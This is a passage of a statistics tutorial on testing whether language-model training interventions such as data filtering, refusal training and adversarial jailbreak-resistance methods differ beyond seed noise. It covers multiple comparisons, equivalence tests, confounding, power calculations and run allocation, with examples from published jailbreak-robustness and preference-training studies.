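Developers often want to know whether filtering and refusal training each beat the baseline, not whether one beats the other. Dunnett's test covers only comparisons with the baseline, so it can use a lower threshold than Tukey–Kramer.

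It also allows for the fact that the comparisons share a baseline. If the five baseline runs happen to come out unusually unsafe, both interventions look good. The correlation between the two comparisons is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_0}\cdot\frac{n_2}{n_2+n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{7}} \approx 0.33$$

where $n_0$ is the number of baseline runs. The threshold is about 2.78, so neither intervention passes. The corrected 95% interval for the benefit of filtering goes from −0.6 to 8.6 points.

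A one-sided version tests only whether an intervention lowers harmful compliance. Its threshold is about 2.3, which both interventions pass. But it can't detect whether an intervention made models less safe, which safety researchers usually need to know too.

Dunnett's test and Tukey–Kramer both assume that the arms are equally noisy. The Games–Howell test doesn't need this assumption because it compares each pair using only those two arms' variances, with degrees of freedom calculated as in Welch's test and a threshold from the studentized range. For filtering against the baseline, t rises to 2.62, but the threshold rises to about 3.3. For refusal training, t is 2.24, and the threshold is about 8 because that arm has only two runs.

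Juarros-Basterretxea, Aonso-Diego and colleagues (2024) simulated three groups with equal means in *Post-Hoc Tests in One-Way ANOVA*. When the groups were the same size but had standard deviations of 1, 5 and 10, Tukey's test gave 8.3 to 10.8 false positives per 100 experiments and Games–Howell gave 5.4 to 6.5. When the largest group was the noisiest, Tukey's test gave only about 2 and Games–Howell about 6. These figures seem to count every false pair separately, since uncorrected tests on equally noisy groups gave about 15, or 5 for each of the three pairs. The simulations did not cover the more dangerous case, in which the smallest groups are the noisiest.

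### Three runs each of DACE and MAGIC

Published results can be much clearer than the invented ones. MAGIC trains a language model to resist jailbreaks by pitting it against a second model that learns to attack it. DACE is a newer method that also rewards the attacker for using varied strategies and keeps training the defender on attacks that worked earlier. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three seeds of each method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

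On 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, attacks succeeded against the three MAGIC models 19.8, 21.2 and 18.1% of the time, and against the three DACE models 6.8, 6.2 and 7.6% of the time. The means differ by 12.83 points, and the standard deviations are 1.55 and 0.70:

$$t = \frac{12.83}{\sqrt{(1.55^2 + 0.70^2)/3}} \approx 13$$

With only two methods, the F ratio is t squared, about 170. The p-value is about 0.0002 with four degrees of freedom, or about 0.001 if the test allows the two methods to have different seed noise. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 10 to 16 points.

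The three MAGIC models are not quite the independent runs of one recipe that this calculation assumes. MAGIC's developers published one, and Yu and colleagues trained the other two, using their own data for the attacker's warm-up training. These two reruns share data, code and hardware with each other and with the DACE runs, but not with the published model. If these conditions affect the score, the three runs differ by more than seed noise. The developers may also have picked the run they published because it turned out well.

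Yu and colleagues checked their setup against the published model and report a difference of only 0.15 points on WildJailbreak. That figure matches the average difference across the two reruns. One scored 1.4 points above the published model and the other 1.7 points below it, so the close agreement is partly luck.

The simplest remedy is to leave the published model out. Comparing two MAGIC runs with three DACE runs still gives a difference of 12.8 points, with a t of about 10 and a p-value of 0.002. The conclusion holds because the difference is much larger than the noise.

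| Measure | Difference (points) | SD, MAGIC | SD, DACE | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 12.83 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.0002 |
| Attack success, DAN | 4.01 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 16 | 0.0001 |
| Attack success, HarmBench adversarial | 2.90 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 6.7 | 0.0026 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest adversarial | 2.35 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 5.3 | 0.006 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.78 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
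| Following instructions, IFEval | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Answering harmless prompts, XSTest | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

DACE did better than MAGIC on the first five measures, and MAGIC was slightly ahead on the last two. Yu and colleagues treat the last two differences as seed noise and say that ranking the methods on those measures would be meaningless.

They judge whether each difference is noise by comparing it with the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. This is a reasonable first check, but it isn't a significance test. If both methods have the same standard deviation and three runs each, the difference must be about 2.3 times that standard deviation to be significant at the 0.05 level.

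### Twenty ways to train on preferences

Li's study of post-training methods clearly shows the drawback of making many comparisons. It compared 19 variants of DPO with DPO itself on school mathematics. Each method had five runs, although some runs may be copies because of a seed fault.

If no variant differed from DPO, 19 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about one significant result on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and gives a threshold of 0.0026.

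| Variant | Difference from DPO (points) | p | Below 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.12 | 0.013 | No |
| DPOP | +3.85 | 0.019 | No |
| AlphaPO | −8.08 | 0.020 | No |
| SimPO | −11.54 | under 0.0001 | Yes |

Someone who had tested only ORPO could have published a gain of 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013. With 19 variants in the study, a p-value that small is not surprising for the best one, even though the ORPO data are the same.

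The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of making even one false claim. A researcher who only wants to choose variants for further study might accept some false claims and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among all claims made. Only SimPO passes with a limit of 5%, but all four variants in the table pass with a limit of 10%. ORPO and DPOP would then be good candidates for a second experiment with new runs, where a single planned comparison would need no correction.

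### Many benchmarks

Testing one intervention on many benchmarks multiplies comparisons in the same way. Yu and colleagues' seed tables contain 17 measures, so a Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0029. The p-values for WildJailbreak and DAN are well below it and the one for HarmBench is just below it, but those for WildGuardTest and AlpacaEval 2 are above it. Yu and colleagues call the AlpacaEval 2 improvement real, and it may be, but a p-value of 0.02 is weak support when there are 17 measures.

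Benchmarks scored on the same models are not independent. A run that happens to produce an unusually cautious model may score well on every jailbreak test. The Bonferroni correction is then still valid, but stricter than necessary. A researcher can avoid most of the resulting loss of statistical power by naming one main benchmark in advance, or by averaging related benchmarks into one score per run and doing a single analysis. An average can hide a serious failure on one benchmark, so the individual scores still belong in the report.

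Counting wins instead can overstate the evidence for an intervention when several comparisons share a training run. In their main safety table, Yu and colleagues report that DACE beat MAGIC in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful prompts. These comparisons cover three base models with one DACE run each, so they are far from 27 independent trials.

The same problem affects one of their significance tests. They used the DACE attacker in four automated attack programs against two commercial models, and it beat an untrained attacker in all eight cases. A sign test, which treats each case as an independent coin flip, gives a p-value of 0.004. But all eight cases use the same trained attacker, so counting them separately is pseudoreplication.

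### No significant difference is not equality

In the invented experiment, filtering and refusal training differ by 1 point (p = 0.64). The 95% interval runs from refusal training being 5.9 points safer to filtering being 3.9 points safer. That range includes differences as large as either intervention's apparent benefit, so we can't conclude that the two work equally well.

Li's study could lead readers to make the same mistake on a larger scale. Li concludes that changes to DPO's loss function bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use the original, but the corrected interval for ORPO's gain runs from about −2 to +10 points. Li also states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting effects of one point or more. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true gain of nearly 8 points to have that chance of being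 detected. A true gain of one point would be detected less than 2% of the time.

Showing that two recipes are practically equal requires an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then has to rule out both a difference above $\Delta$ and one below $-\Delta$, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin:

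$$-\Delta < (\bar y_A - \bar y_B) \pm t_{0.95}\operatorname{SE} < \Delta$$

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.

For DACE and MAGIC on XSTest, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. With a margin of one point, the two methods are equivalent in how often they answer harmless prompts. On IFEval, the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.1, so they are equivalent with a margin of two points but not one. These intervals are more precise than calling a difference "seed noise" because they limit how large the true difference might be.

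In the invented example, the 90% interval for the difference between filtering and refusal training extends 3.9 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not have shown equivalence within two points even if the two means had been identical.

The researcher has to choose the margin based on how the model will be used, not on the data. A one-point rise may be a minor nuisance if it is in needless refusals, but could be unacceptable if it is in help with dangerous requests. If only a loss would matter, the researcher can test that side alone. For example, a developer who wants to show that safety training did not reduce helpfulness does not need to rule out an improvement.

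### What more training runs can't remove

A low p-value shows that two arms differ by more than seed noise. It doesn't show that the intervention caused the difference, because the arms may also differ in other ways. Let $\tau_i$ be the effect of the intervention in arm $i$ and $c_i$ the effect of everything else that is particular to that arm:

$$\bar y_A - \bar y_B = (\tau_A - \tau_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_B)$$

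More runs shrink only the last term. The second term, which statisticians call confounding, is the same in every run, so with enough runs even a small $c_A - c_B$ becomes statistically significant.

Unequal tuning often makes an intervention look better than it is. A developer may try ten learning rates for a new intervention and keep the old settings for the baseline. The best of the ten scores is partly luck, which disappears when the developer retrains with that learning rate and new seeds. Any real gain from the better learning rate remains and can be mistaken for a benefit of the intervention. Li tuned none of the variants, so none got extra attention, but the default settings may suit some methods better than others. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit therefore applies only to these settings and this model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the five methods Li tested.

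The amount of training data can differ too. Data filtering leaves less text, and extra refusal training adds examples, so either could change a model's behaviour regardless of the content removed or added. A developer can check this by training a control arm with the same amount of text removed at random, or with the same number of unrelated examples added.

DACE has this problem because its defender trains on 96 prompts per step, including 32 earlier attacks, while MAGIC's trains on 64. Yu and colleagues added DACE's parts to MAGIC one at a time, with a single run for each version. Replaying earlier attacks lowered attack success by 2.0 points, adding a grid of attack strategies lowered it by another 2.8, and adding a reward for covering that grid lowered it by another 8.2. If these versions are as noisy as the three-seed runs, a difference between two single runs must be about 4.7 points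 to be significant, so only the reward's effect is large enough. The versions with and without the reward both used 96 prompts, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain most of DACE's advantage.

Selecting checkpoints differently across arms can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints from each run and reports the safest one for the intervention but the last one for the baseline. If checkpoints of the same run vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the intervention will look about 2.3 points safer on average, however many runs there are. The developer should use the same selection rule in every arm and apply it to prompts outside the final test. Li's comparison of methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored two reinforcement learning methods at a checkpoint after the first of three passes through the data, so their low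 scores are hard to compare with the rest.

Evaluation settings can change the measured gap even if they are the same for every arm. Only one judge model, Qwen3Guard, scored the three-seed comparison of DACE and MAGIC, and it had also supplied the reward during training. For the single runs in the main tables, the gap on WildJailbreak was 13.0 points with Qwen3Guard as the judge, 21.0 with WildGuard and 0.5 with GPT-4o. DACE still did better in 22 of 24 attack-success comparisons under the two independent judges, so its advantage is not just an artefact of Qwen3Guard. But the t of 13 applies only to Qwen3Guard's verdicts, and more seeds would not have shown how much the gap depends on the choice of judge.

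*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how far evaluation choices can change a ranking. The study tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusals. It varied the prompt template, the sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations on four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth.

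On every benchmark, the order of at least one pair of models depended on the settings. For one pair on TruthfulQA, 48% of the setting combinations gave the opposite order from the majority. On XSTest, all six rankings of the three models occurred, though one of them appeared only at a temperature of 0.7, which the study classes as less standard. On CrowS-Pairs, the reversals disappeared without the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

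These counts include reversals of any size. Each benchmark had only about 295 questions, so nearly equal models could swap ranks because of a few answers. The study also ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and the model's scores differed by up to 22.7 points. Packages can measure different things under the same benchmark name. For instance, one might score the probability of the whole answer and another only the probability of its letter.

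The reversals in ranking show that evaluation settings often favour one model over another, and a setting could favour one intervention in the same way. A developer can check for this without new training by scoring the same models under several settings chosen in advance. If filtering beats the baseline under only one prompt template, the developer should name that template in the claim.

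## How many runs to train and how to divide them

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Before training anything, a developer can choose the number of runs so that the test would probably detect any benefit worth having. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%.

For two arms with $n$ runs each, the requirement is

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

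Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. Setting $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for 90% power or 0.84 for 80%. The measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 90% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference must be another 1.28 standard errors above it. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed.

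### A sample size from three Greek runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their own experiments, using the standard deviation of 4.4 points from three seeds of one recipe. The largest difference they had seen between two single runs was 6.3 points, which gives

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28) \times 4.4}{6.3}\right)^2 \approx 10.2$$

or 11 runs per arm. For a difference of 3.2 points the answer is 40. They could afford neither. A t-test needs about one more run per arm than this, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known.

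A much bigger problem is that three runs give a very imprecise estimate of $\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs goes from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The formula squares $\sigma$, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400 instead of 11. With ten runs, five in each of two arms, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate.

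In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) tested how well such pilot runs work. They drew thousands of pilots and follow-up experiments from a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. Each pilot had five runs per arm, and they put its standard deviation into a similar formula to choose the number of runs for a new experiment. They set the formula to give 80% power, but the experiments reached only 60 to 66%. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, partly because small pilots often miss the rare seeds that train badly.

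Knopov and Shvai address this by putting a pessimistic value of $\sigma$ into the formula, chosen so that the true value would exceed it only a fifth of the time if scores were normally distributed. This raised the power to between 78 and 80% and required about one and a half times as many runs. For the Greek recipe, the pessimistic value is 9.3 points, which would require 46 runs per arm instead of 11. They also advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the test would use data that helped determine the number of runs.

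$\sigma$ should be estimated from runs evaluated on the same benchmark questions, and it should not include variance from the choice of questions. On one language benchmark, Knopov and Shvai found that including this variance would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per arm to 20. Because $\sigma$ excludes it, the conclusion applies only to the benchmark used, not to all similar questions.

Showing that two recipes are practically equal also takes many runs. For an equivalence test with 80% power, $\Delta$ becomes the margin and the two $z$ values become 1.64 and 1.28. With the invented example's standard deviation of 2.3 points and a margin of two points, the test needs 23 runs per arm, even if the recipes are exactly equal. Knopov earlier compared two training methods with two runs each and failed to show equivalence. According to the later analysis, that comparison had about a 3%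 chance of success and needed 12 runs per method.

### What three runs per arm can detect

Differences between small arms are harder to detect because the arms' means are imprecise and because the t-test has a higher threshold when there are few degrees of freedom. With $n$ runs in each of two arms, a difference is significant at 0.05 if it exceeds $t\sqrt{2/n}$ times the measured seed standard deviation, where $t$ is the threshold for $2(n-1)$ degrees of freedom. With three runs per arm, the difference must exceed $2.78 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 2.3, standard deviations.

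| Runs per arm | Smallest significant difference (measured SDs) | True difference detected 80% of the time (true SDs) | The same in points, if the SD is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Adding a third run per arm gives the largest improvement per added run in the table. Even with three runs per arm, a true difference of one standard deviation would be significant only 16% of the time. The significant results would also overstate the difference. Even if the developer knew the seed standard deviation exactly, the measured difference would have to be at least 1.6 times the true one to be significant.

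Rank tests, like permutation tests, can't give a very small p-value with so few runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two arms of three runs with a two-sided rank test, whose smallest possible p-value is 0.10 at that size. It got 0.10 on every metric because the arms never overlapped. The paper rightly notes that this is not a null result, but if the planned threshold had been $p < 0.05$, the test would have had zero power. Four runs per arm lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.029.

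*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends at least ten seeds. That is realistic for the fast simulations in the tutorial's running example, but seldom for language models. The alternative is to look for an outcome with less noise relative to the effect. For example, the three Greek runs differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, but their reasoning was about the same length, with medians of 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with 1,010 for the model before fine-tuning. Two or three runs per arm are plenty for an effect that large. A less noisy metric is useful only if it measures something the developer cares about.

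### Power with three arms

With more than two arms, the power of the F test depends on the arm effects through a single number, the noncentrality parameter:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i n_i\alpha_i^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the arms differ, the F ratio follows a noncentral F distribution with $k-1$ and $N-k$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter $\lambda$. The power is the probability that this F ratio exceeds the usual significance threshold, and statistical software can calculate it.

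Suppose the three invented recipes have long-run averages of 31, 27 and 26%, and $\sigma^2$ is 5. With five, three and two runs, the weighted squared effects add up to 49.6, so $\lambda$ is 9.9. The F ratio then exceeds its threshold of 4.74 in 61% of experiments.

| Runs (baseline, filtering, refusal training) | $\lambda$ | Threshold for F | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 7.2 | 4.74 | 47% |
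| 5, 3, 2 | 9.9 | 4.74 | 61% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 10.0 | 4.74 | 61% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 11.2 | 4.26 | 71% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 14.0 | 3.89 | 84% |

So the invented experiment had a large chance of missing effects as big as the ones it appeared to find. Five runs per arm would be enough for the overall F test but not for a claim about filtering alone, because Dunnett's test would detect filtering's four-point benefit only a little over 60% of the time. A developer who wants to make claims about individual interventions should calculate the power of those comparisons instead of the power of the overall test.

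### Giving the baseline more runs

When several interventions share one baseline, an extra baseline run makes every comparison with the baseline more precise. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of each difference from the baseline is smallest when $n_0 = n\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of interventions, $n$ is the number of runs for each, and $n_0$ is the number of baseline runs. The review *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this rule to Dunnett. With four interventions, the baseline should have twice as many runs as each intervention.

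Compared with giving every arm the same number of runs, the rule lowers the variance of each estimated difference from the baseline by 3% for two interventions, 10% for four and 20% for nine. With ten runs and two interventions, the rule gives 4.1 runs to the baseline and 2.9 to each intervention, which round to 4, 3 and 3.

| Comparison (invented data) | Standard error with 5, 3, 2 | Standard error with 4, 3, 3 |
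|---|---|---|
| Baseline and data filtering | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Baseline and refusal training | 1.90 | 1.73 |
| Filtering and refusal training | 2.07 | 1.85 |

(Both columns use the within-arm mean square of 5.14.)

Moving one run from the baseline to refusal training makes the filtering comparison slightly less precise and the other two more precise. It barely changes the F test's power, but it helps a lot if the developer isn't willing to assume equal seed noise and uses Welch's test instead. If all three arms had the same sample variance, the significance threshold for Welch's test would fall from 10.4 to 6.4, because no arm would depend on only two runs. Four baseline runs and three for each intervention is therefore the better split, unless filtering is the intervention that matters most.

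The square-root rule assumes that all runs are equally noisy and take the same resources. If the baseline has standard deviation $\sigma_0$ and each intervention has $\sigma_1$, the best ratio is $n_0/n = \sqrt{m}\,\sigma_0/\sigma_1$. In the failure-disclosure experiments, the drift penalty roughly halved the standard deviation, so a comparison should have about twice as many runs without the penalty as with it and use Welch's test.

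The square-root rule also assumes that the developer trains all the arms under the same conditions. In *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024) studied medical trials that add a second treatment while the first is under way. If patients change over time and the share assigned to the control group changes too, a simple difference between means is biased. They therefore compare each treatment with the control patients from the same period. This makes earlier control patients less useful, and the square-root rule generally no longer gives the best split. If half or more of the patients join before the second treatment starts, the best plan under their criterion is two separate trials with equal arms.

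A developer who reuses last year's baseline runs has the same problem, because the training code or hardware may have changed since. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* handled such a change well by making it at the same point in both arms. The first run in each arm used four GPUs, and the two later runs used two GPUs and a newer version of the code. Any effect common to both arms therefore cancels in the difference between them and only adds to the spread within each arm. Krishnamachari recommends planning for such changes by running every arm, in random order, within each block of similar conditions.

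### More base models or more runs from each

In nested experiments, the developer also has to decide how many runs to do at each level. Training a new model is expensive and unlearning is cheap, so Lanyon and colleagues derived how many unlearning runs $J$ to do on each trained model for a given computing budget:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{\text{ICC}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

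rounded up. The first fraction is the variance between unlearning runs divided by the variance between trained models. In the second, $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training a model and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the cost of one unlearning run and its evaluation. The rest of the budget goes into as many trained models as it will cover.

Take Random Labels removing a subclass, where the two variances were 43.4 and 7.2. Training took about 990 seconds and unlearning 20. (The published table describes these 20 seconds as including 180 seconds of evaluation, which is impossible, but the recommended run counts fit if the 180 seconds come on top.) That gives

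$$J = \sqrt{\frac{43.4}{7.2} \times \frac{990}{200}} \approx 5.5$$

which rounds up to 6. Ten hours on one GPU would then allow these designs:

| Trained models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard deviation of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.95 |

Doing many unlearning runs on one trained model, which is the usual practice, is by far the worst use of the ten hours. Rough inputs are enough for the rule, since five unlearning runs per model would be almost as good as six.

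The same calculation applies to pretraining and post-training. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in jailbreak vulnerability to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Suppose a developer can afford six post-trained models per arm and is testing a change to the pretraining data. As a percentage of the total variance, the variance of an arm's mean is

$$32 + \frac{19}{6} \approx 35 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{32}{3} + \frac{19}{6} \approx 14$$

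for six post-training runs on one pretrained model and for two on each of three. In points, the standard deviation falls from about 2.8 to 1.8. Even two pretrained models with a single post-training run each, at 2.4 points, would beat any number of post-training runs on one. If pretraining cost 20 times as much as post-training and evaluation together, Lanyon and colleagues' rule would suggest four post-training runs per pretrained model.

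These shares depend on the behaviour and the models. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 pretraining runs of BERT, an older language model, each fine-tuned with five seeds. The pretraining run accounted for 38% of the variance between runs on two language tasks but 13% on a third task, where fine-tuning was unstable. With a share of 13%, two runs on each of three pretrained models would lower the variance by about a third, rather than 60%, compared with six runs on one.

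When the intervention happens in post-training and all arms start from the same base model, the checkpoint's common effect cancels, and six post-training runs per arm give a difference with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. Pretraining more models would waste money if the claim is only about that checkpoint. If the claim is about other base models, spreading the six runs per arm over three checkpoints cuts the variance from the interaction between intervention and checkpoint to a third. Chang and colleagues' 32% doesn't show how large this interaction is, because it combines the interaction with the common effect that would cancel. If the developer already has several checkpoints, spreading the runs over them costs almost nothing.

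### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Starting with three runs per arm and adding more only if the result isn't significant raises the false positive rate, because seed noise can produce a significant result in each new test and the developer stops as soon as one appears. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations of experiments tested after every 10 observations, up to 50. With no real effect, up to 14.3% of these experiments ended in a significant result instead of 5%. According to *Big little lies*, the inflation depends on the number of tests and how much data is added between them, and someone with unlimited resources would always reach significance eventually.

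The same practice also increases the chance of detecting a real effect, because it collects more data. Developers can get this advantage honestly if they plan the extra looks and use a stricter threshold for each. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two standard methods for equally spaced looks. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, which for two looks is a p-value below about 0.029. O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict at first and relaxes later. With two looks, its thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.048, so the final test is almost as powerful as one with no earlier look. These values are only approximate for a handful of runs, because they assume a known seed standard deviation.

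Adding runs for a reason unrelated to the results does not invalidate the ordinary test. For example, a developer might add two runs to every arm because more GPUs became available, without having looked at the scores.

### What to fix beforehand and what to publish

Before the first run, the developer should write down:

- the number of runs in each arm and the seeds
- the main benchmark, the comparisons and the test
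- any planned looks at the data, with their thresholds
- what counts as a failed run, whether to repeat it, and how it enters the analysis

The rule for failures is the easiest to forget, and the hardest to choose fairly later because the developer then knows which arm it would help. Marosi and Antal's rule covers both models that never reach the required skill level and models that have already reached it at their first evaluation. For the second group, they treat the amount of training at that evaluation as an upper bound on the training needed.

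In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in which the prediction failed. They studied which pretrained model to choose when several institutions train a classifier together without sharing their data. Before the main experiment, they committed to a score for predicting which models would help the worst-served institution, and required a correlation of at least 0.6 with a p-value below 0.05. The correlation was 0.617, but the p-value was 0.077, so they reported that the prediction had failed.

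By looking at the data, Naseer and colleagues found a simpler score that fitted the same results better. They therefore wrote down a predicted range of 0.017 to 0.111 for a model they hadn't yet tested, and then measured 0.091. They acknowledge that one success with a range that wide is modest evidence. But readers can tell which result was predicted and which came from exploration, because the published log has a dated entry for every departure from the plan, including a cut in the number of conditions when computing costs exceeded the budget. Naseer and colleagues also released a list of all 313 runs.

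A report should give the number of runs behind every figure, not just a general statement such as "three seeds". Hu and colleagues list every exception to their usual three seeds in an appendix, including the arm that lost a run. Most important, the report should include every run's score, even if no run collapsed. Readers need these scores to repeat a permutation test or to check whether runs with different seeds are copies of one another. The next developer can also use them to estimate $\sigma$, which may make a pilot unnecessary.
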